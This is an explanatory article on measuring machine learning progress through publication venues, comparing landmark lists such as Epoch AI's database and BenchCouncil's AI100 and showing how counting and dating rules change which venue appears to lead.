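# Using publication venues to measure progress in machine learning

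## What does it mean to measure progress by where results are published?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs get better at a task by learning from data. Researchers publish their results at conferences, in journals, on preprint servers and on company websites, all of which are venues. Nearly every result carries a date, a list of authors and the name of its venue, so the field has a public record of its work that goes back more than half a century.

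People who study the pace of AI use publication records in two main ways. Some use a stated rule or a panel to decide which results changed the field and count as landmarks, then sort those results by venue and year. Others count everything a venue publishes. Both methods infer progress from publication records, so whether they work depends a good deal on how papers come to be published.

### How a conference handles a paper

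A machine learning conference is a meeting of several days, usually held once a year, where researchers present new work in talks and on posters. Authors submit complete papers months ahead, other researchers judge them in a process called peer review, and the organisers publish the accepted ones in the conference's proceedings. That peer-reviewed version, or its equivalent in a journal, is the paper's formal publication.

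At the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), for example, a paper takes about seven months to get from submission to presentation. *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) sets a deadline of 6 May for full papers and schedules decisions for 24 September. NeurIPS (2026) lists the meeting dates as 6 to 13 December.

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers describes the review process. Authors upload an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text. Reviewers, many of whom have competing submissions of their own, bid for the papers they would like to review, and the organisers consider these bids when assigning papers. Each reviewer grades a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, writes a provisional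 summary of the reviews. The authors reply, everyone involved debates the paper online, and the area chair makes a decision with a more senior chair. Chairs can overrule reviewers who all agree, but rarely do.

NeurIPS (2025) reported 21,575 submissions to its 2025 meeting and 5,290 acceptances, or about one in four. The review process involved 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, with roughly eleven submissions per area chair.

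Many papers are public well before they are formally published. A preprint is a paper that its authors post openly, usually on arXiv, before peer review or without it. NeurIPS allows preprints but forbids reviewers to look for them, because preprints normally show the authors' names. The publication lag is the time between a result's first public appearance and its formal publication. When NeurIPS has to decide whether one paper came before another, it uses the date each appeared online, and it treats arXiv papers and formally published ones alike. Anyone building a timeline of results also has to choose between the date a paper appeared online and the date it was formally published.

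### Why computing came to prefer conferences

In most sciences, researchers publish in journals for two reasons, according to *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination* in Communications of the ACM. Publication certifies that the work has passed a minimum standard, and it publicizes the work. In computer science, the leading conferences took over much of both roles.

The usual justification for favoring conferences over journals is speed. *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo from the US-based Computing Research Association, makes this argument. At the time, a conference paper took seven months to reach print, while a journal article took one to two years. Conference papers also received four or five reviews, compared with two or three for journal articles, and their authors had to present the work to their peers.

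Speed alone cannot explain why computing favors conferences, though. In *Conferences vs. Journals in Computing Research*, Vardi pointed out in 2009 that physicists share their results quickly by posting preprints, and that the journal *Science* typically reaches a decision in two months, faster than a computing conference. Physics has kept its journals even though it is a fast-moving field.

Grudin's *Conferences, Community, and Technology* gives a more specific explanation. Before the 1980s, conference proceedings were expensive to typeset and hard to get hold of afterwards. Word processors then let computer scientists prepare presentable pages themselves. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which ran many of the big American conferences, printed far more copies than it had attendees and sold the rest cheaply to libraries and by mail order. Conference papers were now permanent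 and easy to find, which had been the purpose of journals. This gave organisers good reason to accept a smaller share of submissions. The 1982 forerunner of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, accepted 45% of submissions, while CHI accepted no more than 25% in any year from 1995 until Grudin wrote. Publishers meanwhile began to discourage authors from reprinting conference papers as journal articles.

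Grudin gives little data for this argument. Unlike speed, though, it explains why computer scientists in Europe and Asia kept treating journals as the main measure of achievement. Professional societies there sold no cheap proceedings.

The preference for conferences has lasted. The association's current advice, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), describes peer-reviewed conferences as computing's primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals". This is a problem for anyone measuring progress, because a quick conference review is often the only check a paper gets. Vardi complained that conference reviewers work under extreme time pressure and fall short of careful refereeing, and that only a small fraction of conference papers ever get a journal version.

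### The main venues

A few venue names come up constantly in records of machine learning. *On the Evolution of A.I. and Machine Learning* (Audibert, Lemos and colleagues, 2023) gives short histories of the older conferences, and most of the founding dates here come from it.

- NeurIPS (known as NIPS until 2018) has met every year since 1987, when it had 90 papers according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*.
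- ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, first met in Pittsburgh in 1980. Its 2026 edition involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, as reported by Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.
- ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is the youngest of the big machine learning conferences. It started in 2013 with 67 submissions, going by a table that Hiemstra (2026) shared on social media.
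- CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, dates from 1983 and covers programs that interpret images.
- ACL is the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society that goes back to 1962, and covers programs that handle human language.
- AAAI, run by the association of the same name, has covered the whole of AI since 1980.
- JMLR and TMLR, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, accept papers all year round. The line between journal and conference is blurry here: NeurIPS (2026) is giving 16 JMLR papers and 64 TMLR papers a place at its December meeting.
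- *Nature* is a general science journal, and a paper there reaches policymakers and scientists in other fields.
- arXiv is the preprint server. It checks no results, so a paper's presence there is evidence of a date and little else.

### Volume counts, landmark counts and shares

Three different numbers pass for "what the venues show", and people mix them up easily.

A volume count is the number of papers a venue receives or accepts in a year, such as the 90 papers at the first NeurIPS or the 5,290 it accepted in 2025. Such counts mostly reflect how much work people do and how they divide it into papers. *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025) found 9,364 papers at the top three machine learning conferences in 2024, and 191 at the top three in algorithms and complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science. Machine learning had 49 times as many papers, but that doesn't mean it made 49 times as much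 progress. Part of the difference is the effort behind each paper. Luo divided the number of university faculty active in each area by the number of papers the area produced, and estimated that one algorithms paper takes about as much effort as three in machine learning. The estimate is rough, since it assumes that faculty everywhere work equally hard and aim mainly at top conferences.

A landmark count is the number of landmark results credited to a venue or a year. It depends on a selection rule, which is the test a result must pass to be counted, such as a citation threshold or a panel's judgement. Different rules can give different counts for the same body of research.

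A share is the fraction of a venue's papers that come from a given country or institution, or are on a given topic. A topic's share can double in a year because researchers moved to it from other topics, even if the field as a whole learned very little.

The choice between these can reverse a conclusion. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), China accounts for 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and the United States for 7.3%. Yet American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, where a notable model is a trained system that meets the research group Epoch AI's criteria for importance. Someone asking "who is ahead?" could take either answer from the same report. (The publication shares are also shakier than they look, because 39% of the papers had no identifiable country.)

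### From a venue to a claim about progress

Suppose a historian finds more landmark papers at NeurIPS in one five-year stretch than in the five years before, and concludes that AI progress sped up. This conclusion depends on four assumptions, each of which can be false: researchers make their results public; venues select those results, by accepting the papers or later giving them prizes; the selected results are mostly the ones that mattered; and the importance of results tracks what AI systems can do.

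Measuring progress by publication fails when a company keeps its work to itself. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model) for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The public can see that these systems exist, but any new methods used to build them may never appear in a paper.

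The selection of papers can also favor mainstream work. NeurIPS warns its own area chairs that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't". Grudin writes that researchers who had submitted two papers often complained to him that the original one was rejected and the dull, incremental one was accepted. Individual stories like this are weak evidence, since authors are poor judges of their own originality. The NeurIPS warning is harder to dismiss because it comes from the people who run the process, although they don't quantify the problem.

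Even a fair venue can select work that turns out not to matter. In 1999, while arguing for the standing of conferences, CRA conceded that some papers in the best venues have no great significance and that some excellent papers appear in lesser ones. It called publication a "useful, but not definitive" sign of impact. One conference accepted more than 5,000 papers in a single year, so acceptance alone can hardly identify the few results that changed the field. People who compile lists of landmark results therefore add another test, such as citations.

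The easiest assumption to overlook is that important papers make AI systems more capable. Audibert and colleagues mention a highly cited 2019 ACL paper by Emma Strubell and co-authors on the environmental effects of creating large language models. That paper gave no AI system a new ability. Other important papers introduce datasets, offer critiques or prove that some approach cannot work. A list of landmark papers will include all of these unless its selection rule excludes them.

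A publication record can miss most results and still be useful for measuring the pace of progress. Changes in its coverage, meaning the share of relevant results it contains, distort the measurement much more than coverage that is low but steady. If 100 important results appear in one period and 200 in the next, a record with 40% coverage in both periods contains 40 and then 80, so it correctly shows the number doubling. But if coverage falls from 40% to 20%, the record contains 40 both times and shows no growth.

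### Who uses these records

Universities probably use publication venues as a measure more than anyone else. Publications at prestigious venues count in decisions about hiring, promotion and tenure, and CSRankings, a widely used ranking of computer science departments, measures research output purely by papers at top conferences, as Luo notes. Stanford HAI uses publication data to follow AI research from year to year. Historians of the field use such data too. Audibert and colleagues traced who cited and worked with whom across the major conferences from 1969, the year of the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, to 2019.

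A hiring committee compares people who published in roughly the same years and under similar conditions, so it can tolerate biases that affect all of them. But someone who wants to know whether AI progress is speeding up has to compare 1995 with 2025, and needs the venues to have worked similarly in both years.

Despite its flaws, publication history is useful for measuring progress over long periods because the alternatives are worse. No benchmark, a standard test that gives different systems comparable scores, runs from the 1960s to the present. For example, a paper at a 1969 conference described QA3, a program that could write other programs and solve practical problems for a simple robot. No common test connects QA3 with a current coding model, but a history of landmark papers can put both on one timeline. The entries also have dates, although publication lag leaves some doubt about which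 date to use. And the record is public, so a sceptic who dislikes one historian's selection rule can apply another to the same proceedings.

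## How is a history of landmark results put together?

A history of landmark results is essentially a table with one row per result, giving its date, its venue and the reason it qualified. The compilers have to choose a pool of candidates, state a selection rule, decide what counts as one result, give each result a date and a venue, and merge duplicates. To compare venues, they also have to allow for how many papers each one accepts. The choices made at each step can change the counts.

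### Candidates and selection rules

The pool is every result that the compilers consider, and their main choice is whether to close it by fixing its contents in advance. The AMiner team at Tsinghua University used a closed pool to rank influential AI researchers, according to Scoop's *The Release Of 2021 AI Most Influential Scholar (2000 Scholars) Annual List* (2021). It held 178,254 papers published from 2011 to 2020 in 49 journals and conference proceedings. AMiner was ranking people, but a historian could look for landmark papers in the same pool. Anyone can repeat a search of a closed pool, but the search will miss important results from anywhere else.

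With an open pool, compilers take candidates from any source, so they should miss fewer important results. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of the field the search covered, because they don't know which results the compilers considered and rejected.

A fixed collection of papers can also be incomplete. *A Bibliography Database for Machine Learning* (2024) offers a single file of references to papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The ICML references come from the conference's online proceedings, which start in 2013, although the conference dates from 1980. A historian who searched this file would find no ICML landmarks from before 2013 and could easily conclude, wrongly, that there were none.

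The next step is to choose a selection rule. This means deciding what to test for, such as citations or expert approval, and, less obviously, whether to use a threshold or a quota. With a threshold, the number of landmarks can vary from year to year, while a quota fixes the total beforehand.

*AI100*, from the International Open Benchmark Council (BenchCouncil), shows how much a quota can distort a timeline. The first edition covers AI achievements from 1943 to 2021 and includes 119 works, or about 1.5 per year. The second covers only 2022 and 2023 and includes about 120 works, or 60 per year. Joining the two lists would make the rate of landmark results appear to jump fortyfold in 2022, because BenchCouncil aimed for roughly 100 works both times.

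### One result or several?

Research groups often publish several papers on the same idea, and anyone compiling a history has to decide whether to count them as one landmark or several. BenchCouncil's list counts three papers on YOLO, a family of programs that find objects in images, as one work. But it counts R-CNN, Fast R-CNN, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which belong to a rival family that does the same job, as four works. BenchCouncil gives no reason for the difference. The list's 119 works have about 150 publications, so counting papers instead of works would raise the total by about a quarter.

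Landmarks are also hard to date. BenchCouncil dates k-means, a method for sorting data into groups, to 1957, but the paper it lists came out in 1982. It also lists ReLU, a simple mathematical function inside many neural networks, as a single work with two papers published 42 years apart, in 1969 and 2011. Either year is a reasonable choice. Someone interested in when the idea first appeared would choose 1969, while someone interested in when it started to matter for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would probably choose 2011.

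Epoch AI has a more explicit rule for dating the models in its database. It uses the date of a model's publication, announcement or release. If it knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. This doesn't affect yearly counts, but a monthly chart of early models would show a false spike every July.

Assigning a venue is difficult because recent papers usually appear in more than one place. According to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), around 80% of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers from 2022 to 2024 are also on arXiv. The compiler of the bibliography file complains that searching for a paper's title often leads to arXiv or a bare PDF instead of the conference's own website. A historian who records the first venue in the search results will therefore credit arXiv for many conference papers. Recording the formal publication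 instead credits the conference, but leaves out results that were never formally published.

The same result can also appear in two papers. In 2013, researchers at DeepMind, an AI company, posted a preprint about the Deep Q-Network, a program that learned to play Atari video games. In 2015, they published a fuller version in *Nature*. BenchCouncil merges the two. Anyone who lists them separately will count two landmarks, one for arXiv and one for *Nature*.

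Duplicates also complicate citation thresholds. BenchCouncil recorded 13,087 citations for the first Deep Q-Network paper and 26,305 for the second. With a threshold of 30,000, neither paper would qualify alone, but together they would. Adding the figures, however, counts many later papers twice because they cite both.

### Allowing for the size of a venue

A venue that accepts more papers has more chances to publish a landmark. Kang, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared two leading conferences in *Could Bibliometrics Reveal Top Science and Technology Achievements and Researchers?* In 2022, CVPR accepted 2,065 papers, while MICRO, a conference on computer processor design, accepted 83.

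Suppose a historian later credits ten landmarks to that year's CVPR and one to MICRO. CVPR has more landmarks, but MICRO has more per thousand accepted papers (12, compared with 4.8 for CVPR).

Dividing the number of landmarks by a venue's size is useful for judging how selective the venue is, or where a typical paper is most likely to matter, but it is the wrong adjustment for measuring the pace of progress. If a conference grew tenfold and published twice as many landmarks, its rate per paper would fall by 80%, even though the field had gained more important results.

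### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the source for Stanford HAI's counts of notable models by country, lists trained models rather than papers. To be included, a model must have a component that learns, must have been trained, and must have reliable documentation of its existence and its relevance to machine learning.

A model in the database then counts as notable if it has any one of the following:

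- more than 5,000 citations (Epoch used to require 1,000)
- a training cost of over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, meaning that on good evidence no other model of its day did better at some worthwhile task
- an equivalent level of historical significance
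- at least as much notability on some other ground, at the discretion of Epoch's staff.

By these tests, 1,128 of the 3,731 models are notable.

Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the cost threshold for later models rises above $1 million, because it is then 1% of that model's cost. The citation and cost tests are also hard for outsiders to check, because the database has citation counts for only 40% of its models and training costs for only 6%.

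The usual evidence for state-of-the-art performance is a top score on a recognised benchmark. Epoch recognises a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue that presents the benchmark as a key result. Peer review of the benchmark's paper can therefore help a model qualify, even if no one reviewed the model's own paper.

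Epoch can also accept other evidence. GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, had no standalone benchmark, but its developers compared it with other models on a weather database, and Epoch found the comparison convincing.

Epoch uses a historical test because many breakthroughs in neural networks performed worse than other techniques of their day, so a rule based only on top scores would miss them. It looks for evidence in later notable models' citations, reviews and textbooks. Staff use their discretion in the remaining cases, such as a model that isn't the most accurate for an important task but gives the best performance at its price.

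Two of Epoch's examples show how its inclusion tests work. Epoch includes SNARC, a machine that Marvin Minsky built in 1951, even though it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed and was one of the first neural learning systems. Epoch leaves out Minsky's theoretical work on the same kind of system, which it considers historically significant, because the work describes no trained model. A list of landmark papers would probably include the theoretical work and leave out SNARC.

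When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch prefers the version trained with the most computing power and adds others only if they are notable in their own right. This rule for what counts as one result is clearer than BenchCouncil's, though it still leaves room for judgement.

Epoch AI's staff have collected models from literature reviews, historical accounts, the bibliographies of notable papers, leading companies' announcements and contributors' suggestions. They also look at highly cited papers from top conferences. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database* explains that they have also used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to find influential work. For new releases, Epoch AI runs an automated Google search each week and adds models that its staff find by hand. The most prominent models should appear in the database within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

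Epoch uses conferences to find models, but its data has no column for a model's venue. It records a title and a link, preferably to a journal or conference paper, a preprint or a technical report. Anyone who wants to count notable models by venue has to look up each one and decide how to handle preprints and duplicates.

### BenchCouncil's AI100

BenchCouncil relies on expert judgement. Its criteria are that a work should be original or pioneering, should have contributed significantly to AI or one of its subfields, and should be widely used or cited by industry or academia. It doesn't say whether a work has to meet all three. It also sets no threshold for "significantly" or "widely", so a reader who disagrees with an entry can't show that it breaks the rules.

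These criteria cover more than trained models, so the list includes the programming language LISP, the image collection ImageNet and the Turing test. Eight of the 119 works are listed without a publication, including IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and Stanford's early expert system Dendral.

Kang and colleagues, writing for BenchCouncil, defend this approach by arguing that bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, can't identify the most important achievements. They make three main objections.

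Citation counts depend on things other than the quality of the work. Well-known researchers and institutions attract more attention, large fields produce more citations than small ones, and authors can cite themselves or trade citations with others. Kang and colleagues point out that a complete solution to a problem in mathematics can gather few citations because it leaves little for anyone to follow up.

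They also object that some major achievements have no paper to cite. Their examples include the Linux operating system, the computer mouse and the x86 instruction set, which is the basic language of most desktop processors.

Their third complaint is that publication metrics reward quantity. Their example is CSRankings, which counts papers at top conferences. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, counts the same as any other NeurIPS paper from 2017. David Patterson, who helped create influential processor designs, doesn't appear in the ranking.

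As an alternative, Kang and colleagues propose comparing achievements that address the same problem. Evaluators first divide a field into problems and sub-problems, then work out how the achievements relate to one another. A pioneering achievement opens a new direction, and a progressive one builds on earlier work and cites it. The evaluators then discard the less significant achievements in four rounds.

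Kang and colleagues suggest comparing two rivals by adding up the logarithms of the factors by which they differ. For example, a method that is 10 times faster and 100 times cheaper than its rival would score 1 + 2 = 3. If it were also 10 times harder to learn, its score would fall to 2. Evaluators still have to decide which differences to include, and it's hard to see what numbers anyone would put on the Turing test.

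Kang and colleagues tested their method on computer chips rather than AI. They compared BenchCouncil's list of 100 chip achievements with CSRankings and with a list of highly cited researchers. None of the top five chip researchers in CSRankings and none of the 98 computer scientists on the highly cited list appeared in BenchCouncil's list.

The disagreement between these lists is weaker evidence against citations than it seems, because the lists cover different periods. BenchCouncil's chip list goes back to the 1940s, and its top contributor is John von Neumann, who died in 1957. CSRankings starts in 1970, and the highly cited list covers all of computer science but only from 2013 to 2023. These lists would name different people even if citations measured importance perfectly, and disagreement between two lists can't show which one is right.

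BenchCouncil doesn't seem to have avoided using citations either. Its third criterion mentions them, and an achievement counts as progressive only if it cites its predecessor. In the 2022–2023 edition of AI100, all but two of the works with a citation figure have more than 200 citations, which looks very much like a threshold, although BenchCouncil doesn't state one. The objections to bibliometrics may still be correct, but AI100 is a poor example of doing without it.

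### The ML Anthology's outside works

ML Anthology, a website that Robin Young maintains, indexes 206,172 papers from 43 major machine learning conferences and journals. Each paper's web address includes its venue and year, which makes it easy to browse a single conference but leaves no obvious place for a book, a thesis or a blog post.

ML Anthology fills that gap with *Notable Works*, a separate list of 50 influential works from outside the indexed venues, dated from 1763 to 2021. The earliest is Thomas Bayes's essay on probability. The 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, appeared in *Nature*. The perceptron, an early neural network, appeared in *Psychological Review*, and Q-learning, a method for learning by trial and error, came from a PhD thesis.

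More recent entries include several blog posts and the 2020 preprint on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as they get larger. One of the blog posts, "The Illustrated Transformer", is on the list because many people learned how Transformers work from it, although it introduced no new method.

Even with a closed pool of 43 venues, a historian would miss the papers on backpropagation and the perceptron. About 40 of the 50 works outside the pool date from before 2000.

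The list has serious limits as a source of landmark counts, though. Its only stated conditions are that a work is influential and comes from outside the index. Its entries include Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround", which introduced the Three Laws of Robotics, and several critiques of AI. These works may well have influenced the field, but they aren't technical results. There is also no matching list of landmarks from inside the index, so no one can use the site to work out what share of important work appeared elsewhere.

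A historian who combined the two parts of the site would also have to watch for duplicates. The outside list has one of the two 2013 papers on Word2Vec, a method for representing words as numbers, and the other appeared at NeurIPS, so the method could be counted twice.

### Citations, judgement and records compared

One rough test of how often citations and expert judgement disagree is to apply Epoch's threshold of 5,000 citations to BenchCouncil's main list, using BenchCouncil's citation counts. Of the 119 works, 100 have at least one paper above the threshold. Eight have no listed paper, and the other eleven have only papers with too few citations.

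The eleven include LISP, for decades a leading programming language for AI, with 2,491 citations, and the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved mathematical theorems, with 1,046. Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, also fell short, because the 2020 paper that made them practical had only 4,136 citations when BenchCouncil compiled its figures. Papers take years to gather the citations by which people judge their importance, a delay called citation lag.

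So the two approaches agree about most of the famous results, which is reassuring for anyone who has only citation data. But the test can't measure how many papers with over 5,000 citations BenchCouncil left out, and BenchCouncil's evaluators also took citations into account.

A citation rule is attractive mainly because other people can check it. It favors popular methods, datasets and software papers, as well as surveys of fashionable topics, which may contain no new result. It excludes unpublished systems, and it leaves out recent work until that work has accumulated enough citations.

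Experts can recognise the importance of a machine with no paper, a paper with few readers, or an idea long before it is widely cited. But their choices depend on what they know and what they think the list is for. For example, ML Anthology and BenchCouncil both include the perceptron and backpropagation, but only one of them includes science fiction.

Under a third kind of rule, a result qualifies if it beats every earlier score on an agreed benchmark. A new model can qualify on the day it comes out, even if its developers aren't famous. This rule is the closest of the three to measuring what AI systems can do, but it leaves out theory, datasets and promising ideas that don't yet work well, such as the early neural networks that Epoch can include only through its historical test.

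Record claims can also be wrong, because researchers usually compare a new method with a handful of older ones and may not use the best available version of each. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* gathers scores from papers on data in the form of a network, such as web pages and the links between them. In 57.3% of the papers with results on one of its datasets, Cornell, every more complex method scored lower than the best known result for a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. A reader of any one of those papers could easily have thought that a more complex method was ahead.

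The figure comes from one dataset in one subfield, and it may be somewhat too high. The leaderboard's creators warn that they sometimes merge scores from tests with different procedures, so the best known score could have come from an easier test. This is also a problem for the rule itself, because even people find it hard to tell whether two scores are comparable, so anyone counting records still has to make judgements.

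### The closure of Papers With Code

Counting records also requires someone to keep the scores. For several years, the main place to look them up was Papers With Code, a free website started in 2018. It linked machine learning papers to their code and ranked their results on leaderboards, including scores it extracted automatically from tables in arXiv papers. Robert Stojnic, one of its creators, counted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards on the site.

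The site shut down in July 2025. Coursera, a provider of online courses, reports that its data remains publicly available. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) describes some of the loss as "not fully recoverable", including historical benchmark tables and links between papers and independent versions of their code. Both accounts could be true if the surviving copies are incomplete. The closure also shows how fragile this kind of record is, since the site was widely used and had the backing of Meta, which had acquired it.

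Epoch had used Papers With Code as a source. Owen and Rahman thank it in the acknowledgements to the database's documentation, along with about ten other collections of models, so Epoch can continue without it. But the state-of-the-art test depends on knowing which model was best at a given time, and the frozen archive doesn't cover models from after July 2025. Epoch and others now have to assemble newer records from separate leaderboards, papers and company announcements. An apparent change in the number of records after that date could therefore come from the change in sources.

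Niels, a member of the open-source team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, has been working on a revival. AI agents read the papers and generate the leaderboards, and Niels checks the results. The first papers added were high-impact ones that Niels already knew were state of the art. Starting with known papers is a quick way to build a useful website, but a historian couldn't yet use the site to find an overlooked record-breaking result.

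## Where did the best-known results appear, and how much does the count depend on the rules?

Counting one set of results in several ways shows how much these choices matter. The table below lists 20 famous results, from backpropagation to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. For each one, it gives the earliest public account by the people who did the work, then the formal publication. Preprints are dated by the month they were first posted, conference papers by the month the meeting began, and journal articles by the month they first came out. The last column gives the publication lag in calendar months.

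The 20 results in the table are not a random sample. All of them concern neural networks, and 12 came from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. The table therefore can't provide an estimate of what share of important machine learning research appeared in *Nature*, but it does illustrate how different rules produce different counts from the same results.

| Result | What it is | First public appearance | Formal publication | Lag |
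|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | The standard way to train neural networks | Technical report, UC San Diego, Sep 1985 | *Nature*, Oct 1986 | 13 |
| LSTM | A network that can remember earlier parts of a sequence | Technical report, TU Munich, Aug 1995 | *Neural Computation*, Nov 1997 | 27 |
| LeNet | A network that reads handwriting | *Proceedings of the IEEE*, Nov 1998 | Same | 0 |
| AlexNet | The image classifier that made deep learning popular | ImageNet contest, Oct 2012 | NeurIPS, Dec 2012 | 2 |
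| word2vec | A way to represent words as numbers | arXiv, Jan 2013 | None (ICLR workshop, May 2013) | – |
| DQN | The Deep Q-Network, which learned to play Atari games | NeurIPS workshop, Dec 2013 | *Nature*, Feb 2015 | 14 |
| GANs | Pairs of competing networks that learn to generate images | arXiv, Jun 2014 | NeurIPS, Dec 2014 | 6 |
| Adam | A rule for adjusting a network during training | arXiv, Dec 2014 | ICLR, May 2015 | 5 |
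| Batch normalisation | A step that makes training faster and more stable | arXiv, Feb 2015 | ICML, Jul 2015 | 5 |
| ResNet | A design that made very deep networks trainable | arXiv, Dec 2015 | CVPR, Jun 2016 | 6 |
| AlphaGo | The first program to beat a professional at full-size Go | *Nature*, Jan 2016 | Same | 0 |
| Transformer | The design behind most current language models | arXiv, Jun 2017 | NeurIPS, Dec 2017 | 6 |
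| BERT | A language model that learns by filling in missing words | arXiv, Oct 2018 | NAACL, Jun 2019 | 8 |
| GPT-2 | A language model that writes by predicting the next word | OpenAI's website, Feb 2019 | None | – |
| Scaling laws | Formulas for how language models improve with size | arXiv, Jan 2020 | None | – |
| GPT-3 | A much larger GPT-2 that picks up tasks from a few examples | arXiv, May 2020 | NeurIPS, Dec 2020 | 7 |
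| AlphaFold 2 | A program that predicts the shapes of proteins | CASP contest, Nov 2020 | *Nature*, Jul 2021 | 8 |
| Chinchilla | A model showing that its rivals had too little training text | arXiv, Mar 2022 | NeurIPS, Nov 2022 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3's successor, which also accepts images | OpenAI's website, Mar 2023 | None | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A model that learned to reason largely by trial and error | DeepSeek's own release, Jan 2025 | *Nature*, Sep 2025 | 8 |

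(NAACL is the North American conference of the ACL, and CASP is a contest in predicting protein structures.)

Some of these entries required judgement. AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 first became public as winning contest entries. Requiring a full paper would date AlexNet two months later and AlphaFold 2 eight months later. DQN, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all reached arXiv within ten days of appearing elsewhere, so a slightly looser rule that allowed for that delay would add three results to arXiv's count.

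LeNet is the hardest to place because different lists cite different papers for it. ML Anthology's list of outside works has the 1998 article. Bau Lab, a university research group that keeps a list of deep learning's "greatest hits", chose a 1989 NeurIPS paper. BenchCouncil lists the 1998 article together with a different 1989 paper, from the journal *Neural Computation*. The networks in these papers aren't identical, and any of the three is a reasonable choice, but the choice can change LeNet's date by nine years and determines which of three venues gets credit.

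### Four counts of the same results

| Rule | arXiv | NeurIPS | *Nature* | Elsewhere | No formal venue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First appearance | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 | – | 20 |
| Formal publication | – | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Main conference tracks only | – | 5 | – | 4 | – | 9 |
| One entry per line of work | – | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 17 |

If results are counted by where they first appeared, arXiv has by far the most and NeurIPS has none, apart from DQN, which DeepMind presented at a NeurIPS workshop. This count shows where researchers post their papers, but it doesn't measure how well any venue identifies good ones, because arXiv doesn't select papers for quality.

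If we count only formal publications, NeurIPS and *Nature* tie at five each. The tie depends on which of the two word2vec papers we include. The table uses the earlier one, which ICLR's reviewers kept out of the main conference. Using the later one, from NeurIPS, would put NeurIPS ahead by six to five.

If only main conference tracks count, nine results remain, with five at NeurIPS and one each at ICLR, ICML, CVPR and NAACL. This rule removes every result in the table from before 2012, along with AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. It may still seem natural to computer scientists, because their field treats conferences as its primary venues.

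The last rule merges results from the same line of work and credits each line to its earliest entry. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 become one line, and Chinchilla joins the scaling laws, which it corrected. Both lines began with a paper that never had a formal venue, so NeurIPS no longer gets credit for GPT-3 and Chinchilla, and *Nature* leads five to three. But a historian could just as well credit each line to its first formally published paper, and then NeurIPS would get credit for both again and tie with *Nature*.

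Readers could also disagree about how many results to merge. LeNet, AlexNet and ResNet could count as one line of work on image recognition, DQN and AlphaGo as a second line, and the Transformer, BERT and the GPT models as a third. Merging them this way leaves 12 lines, of which *Nature* has four and NeurIPS two.

So the leading venue is arXiv, NeurIPS, *Nature* or a tie, and none of these answers involves a mistake.

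### Which year gets the credit

Of the 16 results with a formal publication, seven were formally published in a later year than they first appeared: backpropagation, LSTM, DQN, Adam, ResNet, BERT and AlphaFold 2.

When results are dated by first appearance, the table's peak year is 2020, with the scaling laws, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Dating them by formal publication moves the peak to 2015, with DQN, Adam and batch normalisation, and leaves only GPT-3 in 2020. A peak of three results means nothing in itself, but five years is a large shift for a choice that most lists don't mention.

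Published lists disagree in the same way. BenchCouncil dates BERT to 2018 and Adam to 2014, while Bau Lab dates them to 2019 and 2015. BenchCouncil evidently used the preprint dates here, and Bau Lab the conference dates. BenchCouncil dates LSTM to 1996 and Bau Lab to 1997. The journal article appeared in 1997, and the 1996 date may come from a short paper that the same researchers presented at NeurIPS that December.

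Bau Lab's reading list mixes conference and preprint dates. It dates BERT by its conference and ResNet by its preprint, and it puts GPT-2 in 2018, the year before OpenAI released it. These inconsistencies don't matter much in a reading list, but copying the years into a chart would introduce errors of about a year in both directions.

Arguments about older results are often about whose work counts. For backpropagation, Timelines' *Timeline of machine learning* lists Seppo Linnainmaa's general method in 1970, Paul Werbos's dissertation in 1974 and the *Nature* paper in 1986. BenchCouncil goes back to a 1967 paper by Shun'ichi Amari. Under a strict version of the rule about lines of work, backpropagation would no longer count as a *Nature* result, and its date would be at least 16 years earlier.

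### The same count on another list

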